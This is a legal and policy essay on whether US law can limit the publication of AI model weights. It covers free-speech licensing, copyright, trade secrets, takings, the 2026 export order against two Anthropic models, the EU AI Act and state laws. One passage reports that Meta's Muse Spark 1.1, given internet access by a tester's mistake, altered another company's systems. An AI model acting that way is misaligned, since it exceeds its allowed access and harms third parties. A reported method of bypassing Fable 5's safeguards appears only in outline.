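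A better law might let the agency refuse permission to publish only when a named test shows that the model, after hostile fine-tuning, makes a novice much more likely to complete a particular kind of attack. The agency might have 45 days to decide and would have to defend a refusal before a judge. The owner would know in advance what to test, and the judge would have a specific test result to review.

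Two of the safeguards are hard to apply to weights. One is the deadline in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), where the Supreme Court required film censors to license a film or go to court within a short, fixed time. If an agency misses the deadline for a dangerous model and the owner may then publish the weights, nobody can correct the mistake, whereas a censor's missed deadline means that people see a film they perhaps should not have seen. A law could address this by letting the agency ask a judge for a brief extension to finish testing. The owner could offer hosted access in the meantime, so the public could still use the model.

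The other difficulty is that a release rule may require the developer to show that its model is safe. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers either to certify that they had reasonably ruled out certain extreme dangers or to take precautions that probably weren't possible for open-weight models. If weights are speech, a law would have to put the burden of proof on the government instead. The government could still require the developer to run the tests and hand over the results, and then use those results to justify refusing release.

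Salib and colleagues thought SB 1047 would have survived a First Amendment challenge because it restricted models based on what they could do and left developers free to publish those they could certify. They thought a state could have made it unconstitutional by rejecting every certificate without reading it or by setting standards that no model could meet.

### How narrow the limit would have to be

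A license can have every safeguard and still fail if it covers too much. A rule against publishing any model trained with more than a certain amount of computing power would be easy to apply, and it might survive intermediate scrutiny if size were a reasonable guide to danger. It would probably fail strict scrutiny, because it would block a large model whose developer had removed the dangerous knowledge and allow a small model trained specially for hacking.

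A rule based on tests of a specific danger would do better. Mark and Scher point out that the law has to be narrow but doesn't have to be perfect. They also cite *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court let the government stop a charity from teaching conflict resolution to two groups the government had designated as terrorist. The government didn't have to prove that either group was about to attack the United States. If preventing help to terrorists can justify a limit on teaching negotiation, it could presumably justify a limit on publishing a model that tests show would help them make a biological weapon. The comparison isn't exact, because the charity planned to work with particular groups, while a developer publishes to everyone and means no harm.

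Under strict scrutiny, an owner could also propose a less drastic alternative to a ban. It might offer to delete the part of the model that contains advanced virology, or to delay release by three months while software companies fixed their products. If the alternative worked, the government would have to accept it. The owner would need evidence from worst-case tests to support its offer.

Limits on research would face a much harder legal test. Some people want the government to classify dangerous AI research, as it does with nuclear weapons research. Mark and Scher regard this as an outright prior restraint on speech, so the government would have to prove direct, immediate and irreparable damage. It could rarely prove this about a paper on a more efficient training method, because readers would still have to build something with the method before it caused damage. The Dutch government could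 require Ron Fouchier to get an export license for his bird flu paper, but the U.S. district court in *Bernstein* held that a similar requirement for a scientific paper was unconstitutional. An American developer might therefore be unable to publish its weights but free to publish a full account of how it made them. That account would mainly help rivals that could afford to train their own models.

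## Property rights and the limits of government power

A developer that can't rely on free speech might argue instead that the weights are its property and that the government may not stop it from giving them away. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because US law may not treat weights as property in the way it treats a house or a novel, and owning something dangerous seldom includes a right to hand it out. The developer has a better chance of winning if Congress never authorized the restriction, or if officials imposed it without giving reasons or letting the developer respond.

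### Copyright in weights

Copyright protects most software, but Henderson and Lemley (2025), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, argue that it probably doesn't protect model weights. Copyright requires a human author, and nobody writes the numbers in a model. The US Copyright Office compares a person who prompts an image generator to a customer instructing an artist, because the machine decides how to carry out the instructions. Engineers who choose training data and methods have no more control over individual weights than that person has over the image. Copyright also excludes procedures and methods of operation, and weights serve only to turn inputs into outputs.

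An owner could reply that copying a whole program as object code infringes copyright, even though object code is just as unreadable and functional as weights. Henderson and Lemley answer that object code is a translation of source code that a programmer wrote, while weights have no such original.

The developer might also claim that the weights are protected as a database of their training text. The United States has no separate database right and protects a collection only if someone chose or arranged its contents creatively, which taking everything available on the internet doesn't satisfy. A developer could instead claim copyright in training text it wrote itself, arguing that the model stores copies of it. But authors suing AI companies make the same argument about their own books, so developers probably wouldn't want a court to accept it.

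Copyright protection for model weights is weak, so a license is a poor substitute for withholding a dangerous model. Meta sent takedown notices to sites hosting unofficial copies of its Llama model, then gave up as the copies spread and people contested the notices. A license can still bind people as a contract, but only if they agreed to it, and people often repost published models with the terms changed or missing. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its rules against harmful use.

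### Trade secrets and the right to exclude

Trade secret law protects unpublished weights much better. Under federal law, information qualifies if it is valuable because others don't have it and its owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights of a closed frontier model easily meet both conditions. The owner can sue a thief or an employee who leaks them, and prosecutors can bring criminal charges. The owner can't sue a rival for independently training an equally good model.

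Trade secret protection lasts only while the weights stay secret, so an owner that publishes them gives it up. If a thief posts them, the owner can still sue the thief but can't make the weights secret again. A ban on publication therefore leaves the owner's trade secret intact, because it requires the owner to keep the weights secret, which the owner must already do to keep the protection.

Copyright and trade secret law let an owner stop other people from doing certain things with its property, but they don't give the owner permission to distribute that property. A company with a patent on a drug can keep rivals from making it, but can't sell the drug until the Food and Drug Administration approves it. Similarly, if Congress extended copyright to weights, owners could sue more people for copying them but would have no new right to publish. Owners may publish weights today because no law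 forbids it, and their property rights would not defeat a law that did.

### When a limit becomes a taking

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use. Weights probably count as property for this purpose while they are secret. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that a pesticide company's secret test data was property, and that the government might owe compensation for disclosing data it had promised to keep confidential. An owner of weights would have a strong claim if the government posted them online or gave them to a competitor, but a much weaker one if the government required the owner to keep them secret.

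The government nearly always has to pay when it seizes property. When it only limits how owners use their property, courts usually apply a test from *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), in which the city had refused to allow an office tower above Grand Central Terminal. Courts consider how much the owner loses, whether the owner invested with the reasonable expectation of being free to do what the rule forbids, and what kind of action the government took. The terminal's owner lost, partly because it could keep running the station and renting out space there.

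*Andrus v. Allard* (1979) involved a restriction closer to a ban on publishing weights. Congress had banned the sale of eagle feathers, and officials applied the ban to feathered artifacts that people had legally acquired before it took effect. Traders could no longer sell these artifacts, but they could keep them, give them away or charge people to see them. The Supreme Court found no taking, although the ban removed the most profitable use of the artifacts. A developer that could not publish its weights but could still sell hosted access would lose less than the traders did, because hosted access is how most frontier developers make their money.

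Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would earn its owner $500 million through hosted access, or $600 million if the owner published the weights and sold support to companies that used them. A ban on publication would cost the owner $100 million, or about 17%. Owners have lost court cases over much larger proportional losses. In 1915 the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking in a residential area, even though the owner said it cut the value of his land from about $800,000 to $60,000.

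Some owners would have a better case. A small company that can't afford servers and earns all its money by supporting published models might lose nearly everything. So might an owner that spent heavily because officials had told it in writing that it could publish. If the government also banned hosted access, the model would have little commercial value left. The Supreme Court usually treats a rule that removes all economic value from land as a taking, but it has said that owners of other goods should expect new rules that may make those goods worthless to sell. It has also held, in a case about a 32-month halt to building around Lake Tahoe, that a temporary freeze is not automatically a taking.

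An owner that won a takings claim might still be unable to publish the weights. The Fifth Amendment usually requires compensation rather than the owner's permission, so the government could pay the owner and keep the restriction. That could be worth the expense for a model that might help start an epidemic.

### Why the government once owned all nuclear fuel

The United States has controlled nuclear material much more strictly than anyone needs to control model weights. In 1946 Congress made the new Atomic Energy Commission the owner of all fissionable material in the country and promised compensation to anyone who already had some. In 1954 it let private companies run reactors, but the government kept title to the fuel and leased it to them. Congress allowed private ownership in 1964, but companies still need a license to hold or transfer the material.

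Before 1964, a power company could use nuclear fuel without owning it, and even after companies could own the fuel, they couldn't freely give it away. Whether a developer owns its weights therefore has little bearing on whether it may publish them. It also means that the government doesn't have to take over AI companies to stop them from publishing a dangerous model.

State ownership would be much harder to justify for model weights than for fissionable material. The government had produced almost all of the country's fissionable material during the war, whereas private companies pay to train frontier models and could demand enormous compensation. Congress also clearly authorized nuclear licensing by statute, but it has passed no similar act covering AI models.

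### The June 2026 order

The Commerce Department nevertheless used its power over exports to stop the use of two models in June 2026. On June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a license before giving any foreign person, anywhere in the world, access to Mythos 5 or Fable 5. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationalities on short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

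*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes how the government's and Anthropic's accounts of the danger differed. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said a trusted partner of the company and the government had found a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards that could make a cyberweapon work. Press reports identified the partner as Amazon. Sacks also said that officials asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that the company refused. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that an official told Fox Business the company's "recklessness" had damaged the government's trust. Anthropic said the method was narrow and had revealed only a few minor software flaws, which the government already knew about and other public models could also find.

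On June 23, Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the US government. *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the American company, which has developers in Canada, had built its legal software on Fable 5. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026), the company claimed a contractual right to use the model and argued that the Commerce Department had exceeded the powers Congress gave it. It asked the federal court in Washington to cancel the order and forbid its enforcement.

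Three days later, Lutnick let certain trusted partners use Mythos 5 again, along with their foreign employees and Anthropic's. Fable 5 remained unavailable. The government lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed to add safeguards, and both models returned on July 1. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (2026) argues that the order was hard to sustain while people could get comparable capabilities elsewhere.

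No court appears to have ruled on Legion's suit by early December 2026. The government can argue that nothing is left to decide, since Legion has its model back. The Dutch courts left the main question in Ron Fouchier's bird flu case undecided for much the same reason. Legion could reply that the Commerce Department might send another letter at any time, and that each order could end before a judge could review it.

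### Whether hosted access is an export

Someone in Canada who uses a hosted American model receives only its answers. The Commerce Department could stop this use under export law only if it treated the use as an export.

The rules cover more than shipments abroad. If a company in Ohio shows controlled technology to a Canadian engineer in its own office, the law can treat this as an export to Canada. But the company has to release the technology to the engineer, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that giving users access to a hosted model releases it, because they never see the model's weights, design or source code. The Commerce Department said in opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software over the internet is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Mayer Brown notes that all three opinions were still on the department's website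 when the department sent the letter. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law didn't cover it.

The government's best reply may be that a foreign laboratory can get some of the benefit of having the weights through distillation, which means training its own model on the answers. Harvard Law Review compares this to ordinary software. An engineer can work backward from object code to source code with enough effort, yet the rules don't count giving object code to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Rozenshtein suggests the government could also argue that a model's answers are themselves controlled technology if they contain information needed to build a cyberweapon. That might justify blocking dangerous answers, but it is a weak reason to cut off a company that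 uses the model to draft contracts.

The order was also much broader than the rule it cited. That rule concerns military intelligence users in listed countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, while the order covered foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for concern about foreign intelligence services, but found no precedent for a worldwide license requirement on those grounds.

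### What the order implies for publication

Nobody had proposed publishing the weights of Mythos 5 or Fable 5, so the episode is not a precedent for banning publication. But export law fits weights better than it fits hosted access, because someone who receives the weights has the technology itself. Rozenshtein calls weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls.

Export rules generally exempt software and technology that are freely available to anyone, and the short-lived 2025 export rule on weights also exempted published models. An owner might therefore need a license to send its weights to a colleague in Toronto but not to post them publicly. The Commerce Department could try to act while the weights were still secret, but the owner would reply that the exemption protects publishing. Congress could settle this by stating whether the exemption covers the first release of a dangerous model.

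An export limit would also restrict publishing weights more than it would restrict serving a model to users. With time, a company can learn to check its users' nationalities and keep serving Americans. But nobody can post weights on the open internet for Americans only, so a rule against giving them to foreigners would amount to a complete ban on publishing them.

Timing also matters more for publication, because a letter like the one to Anthropic would come too late if the company had already published the weights. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help once weights are public, but only at certain chokepoints.

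### The need for clear authority from Congress

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, and the Supreme Court has recently read those powers more narrowly. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held that the Environmental Protection Agency could not push power companies from coal toward other sources of energy without clear authorization from Congress. Under the major questions doctrine, courts now expect such authorization for any agency decision of great economic or political importance. In 2024 the Court also told judges to stop deferring to agencies' interpretations of unclear laws.

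Mark and Scher have no doubt that a federal licensing system for AI models would raise a major question. They examine the Defense Production Act, which President Biden used in his 2023 order on AI, and find that it doesn't give the president enough power to restrict publication. Congress wrote the act to secure scarce supplies for the military. Weights aren't scarce, since anyone who has them can copy them, and a limit on publication would reduce their supply. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can write standards for AI but can't punish a company for ignoring them. Mark and Scher conclude that Congress has to pass a new law.

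The government would have a stronger position if it defended a limit on publishing weights on national security grounds, because judges usually defer more to the president on such matters. That defense would work better for an export order on one model than for a permanent licensing system covering every developer in the country. States have general power to protect public safety and don't need permission from Congress to use it, though a federal law could override state law.

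A new law would also have to let the agency work quickly. Mark and Scher calculate that White House review of a major proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment usually takes another 30 to 60, and a final review can take 90 more. Those steps add up to seven or eight months, not counting the time to write the rule. The measured gap between closed and open models in cybersecurity is about four to seven months, so danger tests set this way could be out of date the day they took effect. Congress could shorten the process. Agencies can skip public comment in emergencies, but courts allow this only reluctantly.

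### Notice, reasons and appeal

Even when Congress has authorized it to act, the government must use a fair procedure before it takes away a person's property or an established legal entitlement. This usually means notice, a hearing and an impartial decision-maker. Courts decide how much procedure is enough by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of a mistake and whether better procedures would prevent it, and the government's needs.

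An owner has a stronger claim to a hearing after receiving permission to publish than before. Mark and Scher compare two Supreme Court cases from the early 1970s. A professor whose one-year contract had run out had no right to a hearing, because he had no promise of another year. But Georgia could not suspend an uninsured driver's license after an accident without first considering whether he might be at fault. Mark and Scher suggest that AI licenses should expire unless the government renews them, so that no company gains a permanent entitlement. This would work for hosted access but not for publication, because published weights can't be recalled when the license expires.

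In an emergency, the government may sometimes act before giving the owner a hearing. This is easier to justify for unpublished weights than for most property, because an owner that officials wrongly stopped can still publish later. A short hold followed by a prompt hearing would therefore be fair to most owners, but a hold with no end date would not be.

The June order fell well short of this. Anthropic may have had informal warning, if Sacks is right that officials first asked it to fix or withdraw the model. But the letter took effect immediately and, as Harvard Law Review observes, didn't explain which uses in military intelligence the models made possible. Export law also exempts most of the Commerce Department's decisions from the usual rules on public comment and court review, although courts can still consider whether an order violates the Constitution or exceeds the department's powers.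 If Congress used export controls as the model for limiting publication, it would need to add a right of appeal.

Developers also need to be able to read the rules. The administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for frontier models in August 2026 but kept it from the public, according to Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, which calls the framework voluntary "in name only". In October, Conner (2026) noted in *The Many Open Questions* that it was still unclear which models the framework covered. An owner can't show that its model meets a secret standard, and a judge can't easily tell whether officials applied that standard consistently.

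An owner that the government singles out may also have a claim. In 2000 the Supreme Court let a woman sue her village for demanding a 33-foot strip of her land in return for a water connection when it had asked her neighbors for 15 feet. Rozenshtein wrote that the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities. Mark and Scher think a developer would rarely win such a claim, because officials need only a rational reason for treating it differently, but they advise regulators to record that reason.

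Such a record mattered in the Pentagon blacklisting case that Anthropic won in August 2026. Earlier that year the government had declared the company a risk to national security, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. After the government produced its evidence, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the record "slim" in its *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

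Anthropic did worse in a narrower case about a different Pentagon rule. A divided panel of the federal appeals court in Washington accepted the government's national security reasons, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Denies Anthropic's Security Risk Suit Against DOD*, and Anthropic has asked the court to reconsider. If an owner challenges a ban on publication, a judge might likewise accept the government's reasons without examining them closely. Officials can't count on that deference, though, and would have a stronger case with a test report showing what the model could do after retraining.

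## Choosing the form of a legal limit

Congress could pass a limit on publishing weights that respects speech and property rights but does little good. It can choose from at least seven legal instruments, which range from the lightest, requiring owners to disclose information about their models, to a ban on publication.

| Instrument | Usual trigger | Who decides about publication | Cost to a small developer | How it fails |
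|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Revenue or computing power above a threshold | The owner | Low: staff time to write documents | The owner describes the danger accurately and publishes anyway |
| Notice before release | A plan to publish a covered model | The owner, after a wait | Low, plus the delay | Officials lack the staff or power to act on the notice |
| Mandatory testing | Computing power, or a score on a quick test | The owner, unless the law forbids publishing a model that fails | High: experts, special data and computing | Testers miss the danger, or a bad result has no consequences |
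| Staged access | A worrying test result | The owner or an outside body, one stage at a time | Fairly high: vetting users and running servers | A vetted user leaks the weights, or vetting shuts out people who need them |
| Liability | Harm that has already happened | The owner, with a court judging afterward | Insurance, or a risk of bankruptcy | Victims can't trace the attack to the model, or the owner can't pay |
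| License | A plan to publish a covered model | An agency | High: tests, lawyers and waiting | The agency is slow, mistaken or open to political pressure |
| Ban | A category written into the law | The legislature, in advance | The whole value of publishing | The category is wrong, or people get the weights elsewhere |

Requiring disclosure or notice can influence a developer's decision about publishing a model while leaving that decision to the developer. A company that has to report a bad test result publicly may prefer not to publish the model. Notice also gives other people time to prepare, but this helps only if they use it. After 2000, the Commerce Department required people who posted encryption source code to notify it, which took almost no effort and gave officials no chance to object. A month's notice of a model that is good at hacking would be more useful if software makers spent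 the month fixing their products.

Testing is much harder on small developers, because a test costs about the same whoever made the model. If a full worst-case test costs $500,000, that is 0.05% of a $1 billion training budget but 25% of a $2 million one. A government could pay for the tests or exempt small companies, but an exemption would miss a small company with a dangerous model.

Liability lets developers publish without advance permission, but it depends on finding out which model an attacker used, and a fine-tuned copy may have several makers who blame each other. One variant would make hosting companies liable. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that in 2025 the Trump administration considered letting American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. This would make a company that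 an American court can fine responsible even when the developer is in Beijing, but it would not affect attackers who run the model on their own machines.

The main difference between requiring a license and requiring testing is that, if the agency does nothing, the owner may publish a tested model but not an unlicensed one.

### The export rule of January 2025

The Biden administration put some weights under export control in its last week. The *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. The bureau planned to refuse most applications. Companies from a list of close partners, such as Britain, Japan and Taiwan, could receive weights without a license if they met security conditions. The rule did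 not restrict hosted access.

The bureau worried that a terrorist group might gain permanent use of a stolen model's full capabilities, but it exempted published weights, which such a group could download. It explained that nobody was known to have published a model above the threshold, and that the best open models were weaker than the best closed ones. It judged that the benefits of publication "currently outweigh the risks", citing small research groups that study AI safety and small companies that had built translation software on open models. It said the government would keep watching for greater risks.

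Those reasons fit the open models of January 2025, but the exemption covered any published model, however capable. A developer that couldn't get a license to send its weights to one company in Brazil could still have posted them for everyone. Few developers would have given up a valuable trade secret to avoid licensing, so the exemption mattered less for companies that kept their weights secret than for those that already planned to publish.

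The rule also exempted closed models less capable than the best published one, since nobody needs to steal a model weaker than one they can download. This applies the marginal-risk method to theft, and it has the same drawback as when owners apply the method to publication. Each stronger open release would have loosened the control on closed models too.

The Trump administration dropped the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries by placing them in a second tier, and it promised a replacement. Neither reason concerned how dangerous the weights were, so the reversal is poor evidence for or against controlling them.

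### The voluntary review of 2026

A year later the same administration set up its own review. An earlier draft of the order had proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. The order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026 instead asks developers to volunteer their models for up to 30 days before release, and states that it creates no license or permit. The law firm HSF Kramer questions how voluntary the review is, since the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's models ten days after the signing.

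That threat works better against hosted models than against open ones. Officials can cut off a hosted service at any time, so its owner has a lasting reason to cooperate. An owner that plans to publish a model's weights has to satisfy officials only once, before release.

Because the administration keeps the detailed framework secret, outsiders know about it from people who attended briefings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but defines neither term. During the review, the developer would have to keep the model in a high-security environment, limit its own employees' access and log who used it. The framework excludes open models and states that nothing in it restricts them after release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026)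 cites three people familiar with the policy for the exclusion. The exclusion may not last, since officials told companies that they were considering adding open-weight models, according to *SCOOP* (Mitchell, 2026).

In *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, MacCarthy (2026) attributes the exclusion of open-weight models from the review partly to a campaign by Nvidia and a new association of smaller technology companies. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, thinks the campaign was right to oppose a ban on open models but wrong to win them an exemption from safety rules. His best example is Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model. During a security test, an outside tester's mistake gave the model access to the internet, and it altered another company's internal systems. By August, Meta planned to publish the weights of a newer version,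 1.2. Under the reported terms, that decision would exempt version 1.2 from the review, although its tendency to break into other systems would be no less worrying.

Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher, defends the exclusion in the Washington Examiner's *Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke* (2026). He argues that strangers will turn a published model into thousands of variants, so a government test of the original could be out of date within days yet still give users false confidence. He adds that large companies could withstand months of review but small American developers could not, and that China would gain. He would rather test high-risk systems as people use them, with their tools, passwords and network access.

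The objection about variants is strong against testing the model as released, but much weaker against worst-case testing, which is meant to cover those variants. Testing systems in use is a good way to prevent accidents at a bank or a power company, but attackers won't submit their systems for testing. Oktenli's point about cost is harder to answer. It justifies limiting testing to the few models that might be dangerous, but not exempting a model because its owner plans to publish it.

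The exclusion could also help companies trying to catch up with the leaders (Fortune, 2026). Many of the best open models are Chinese, so some of the experts who spoke to Axios expect the exclusion to help Chinese developers, an effect that was presumably unintended.

The framework's secrecy makes matters worse for the developers it leaves out. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the White House previewed the framework mostly for large companies, and that more than 25 organizations from the left and right asked for its release. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that it was still unpublished on September 10, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about it. A small company that hosts a model now and may publish its weights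 later can't check whether it is exempt.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also exempts open-source models, except the most capable ones, from some requirements. A developer that qualifies does not have to write the technical documentation that other developers must provide to regulators and to companies building on their models. To qualify, it must publish the weights and let anyone use, change and share them. It must still respect copyright and summarize its training data.

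The exemption ends when a model poses "systemic risk". The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations does, a tenth of the threshold in the American export rule. The developer has to notify the European Commission and can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a smaller model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities. Developers of models in this category have the same duties whether the model is open or closed. They must test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

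None of this requires developers to get permission before publishing. The Commission can order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A recall would be nearly useless once people had downloaded the weights. The possible fine is more useful because the developer has to consider it before publishing.

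A voluntary Code of Practice, finished in July 2025, explains how developers can comply. Özcan and colleagues observe that the code provides for safeguards before release and warnings to users because an open model is hard to monitor afterward. Signatories promise to protect a model's weights from theft only until they publish them, and they need not protect a model that is weaker than one already public. European law therefore relies on the risk assessment before release to stop a dangerous publication.

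### California, New York and Illinois

The three main American state laws don't require anyone to get permission before publishing weights. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, protect whistleblowers and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), the act applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, gives them 72 hours to report an incident, and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The version New York legislators first passed would have forbidden releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law doesn't include that rule.

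Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Outsiders often can't tell whether a company has followed a release policy like DeepSeek's, and audits address that weakness.

Disclosure laws can limit publication indirectly. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own safety framework, so if the framework promises not to publish models above some level of danger, the state can enforce that promise. But the maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is 1% of the gain for a developer that expects to make $100 million by publishing. The law also gives cautious lawyers a reason to keep the promise vague.

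The federal government has also asked for audits. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump and technology executives agreed in September on voluntary standards, including independent audits, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. On December 3, Reuters reported that six companies, including Meta and Nvidia, would hire outside auditors by the end of the month.

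### Current proposals

Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants mandatory tests of open and closed models for cyber, biological and alignment risks. Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. He thinks the tests would have to be global to be effective, and that China might cooperate at least on biological weapons, because an epidemic would threaten it too.

His July statement doesn't specify what should happen to a model that fails. MacCarthy thinks mandatory reviews are ineffective unless the government bans models that fail them. He would enforce the ban through model-hosting sites such as Hugging Face and through cloud companies. The ban would keep most honest businesses away from a banned model and make it harder for amateurs to find. A determined attacker could still use a private copy, and a cloud company can't easily tell which model a customer is running.

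Anthropic has since drafted a more detailed answer in a confidential bill, which it had been circulating in Congress before Politico published it on October 16, 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that, under the bill, the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Model evaluators would not need a license. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. Anthropic's bill would also override some state laws, and the company promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough".

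The court showing protects owners well because the government carries the burden of proof and a judge decides, as free speech law might require anyway. But "imminent" suits hosted models better than weights. Officials can go to court when a hosted model becomes dangerous. Published weights, however, might help someone carry out an attack two years later, and the last chance to prevent that is before publication, when there may be no imminent attack. A judge who read "imminent" strictly would almost never block a release. Congress could avoid this by having judges ask instead whether publication would create a serious risk that nobody could later reverse.

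Özcan and colleagues propose tiers of access instead of a single decision to publish or withhold. Most models would stay open to everyone. A frontier model that exceeded a safety threshold but was valuable to science would go only to approved researchers, much as UK Biobank shares medical data. Others could experiment in a sandbox, a closed environment where they can use the model without receiving its weights. Some future models might be too dangerous for any of these tiers. National AI safety institutes would develop the thresholds and tests, and developers would pay to run the access programs.

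Giving weights to approved researchers becomes riskier as more of them receive copies, because a single leak makes the weights public. Suppose each approved laboratory has an independent 1% chance per year of leaking its copy. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then about 18% with 20 laboratories and about 87% with 200. The middle tier therefore works only for a small group or for a short time, for example while software companies repair their products. A sandbox avoids this problem, but a hospital that has to run the model on its own machines can't use one.

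The most restrictive proposal, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, has not become law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it in September 2026. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence.

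The bill would stop companies from building such models, not just from publishing them. In one respect this is more consistent than a limit on publication, because nobody can steal the weights of a model that doesn't exist. But it would also take away the benefits of hosted access, which every less restrictive limit preserves. The bill goes further than necessary if the only worry is that strangers will get the weights, and makes more sense to someone who thinks the models would be dangerous even in their owners' hands.

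### One model under three rules

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer wants to publish a model that can break into well-defended company networks by itself. No published model can do this yet, but a comparable one will be public in five months. Until then, publishing the weights would give honest users 2 more units of benefit a month than hosted access would, and attackers would do 3 more units of harm a month. If trusted defenders could use the hosted model for three months first, they would repair enough flaws to reduce the extra harm to 1 unit a month.

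Under a disclosure law, the owner publishes a safety report and the weights on the same day. Over five months the public gains 10 units and loses 15, for a net loss of 5. Under a staged-access law, defenders get their three months before the owner publishes. In the remaining two months the public gains 4 units and loses 2, for a net gain of 2. Under a licensing law, an agency tests the model for 45 days, finds that publishing it would do more harm than good and refuses permission, so the public neither gains nor loses.

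The ranking depends on the facts. If many of the flaws were in hospital equipment that nobody can update, the head start would achieve nothing. If the model helped attackers so little that it did only 1 unit of harm a month from the start, a competent agency would grant the license at the end of its 45 days.

| Situation | Disclosure | Staged access | License |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defenders can repair the flaws | −5 | +2 | 0 (refused) |
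| Defenders can't repair the flaws | −5 | −2 | 0 (refused) |
| Attackers gain little | +5 | +2 | +3.5 (granted after 45 days) |

Disclosure works best for a model that turns out to be fairly harmless, staged access for a danger that defenders can fix, and a license for a danger they can't fix. A law could combine the three by letting the agency approve, delay or refuse a release according to the test results. That would work only if the agency could tell these situations apart. They differ mostly in how fast defenders can respond, which is harder to measure than what the model can do.

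In the United States, the developer in this example would currently face rules close to those in the disclosure column. If it were large enough, state law would require it to publish a safety framework. The federal review apparently would not apply to it.

### Computing power or tested capability as the trigger

Most of these instruments need a trigger that determines which models they cover. Computing power used in training is the easiest to apply. A developer sets its computing budget before training, so it knows early whether a rule will apply, and it can't lower the figure by deliberately doing badly on a test. In 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security called computing power "a reasonable proxy" for a model's performance, and said it would consider better measures as they appeared.

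Training compute has become a much less reliable proxy for capability. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The 2025 export rule would not have covered them, and California's law uses the same figure to define a frontier model. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), estimated that training becomes about six times more efficient each year. At that rate, a model that needs 10^26 operations today would need about 1.7 × 10^25 in a year and 2.8 × 10^24 in two, below even the European threshold.

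Legislators could keep lowering the computing threshold, but each reduction would make the law cover more harmless models. Computing power also doesn't indicate a model's subject, and a protein model that could help someone design a virus may be tiny compared with a chatbot. Distillation can also give a small model some of a large one's ability with a fraction of the computing.

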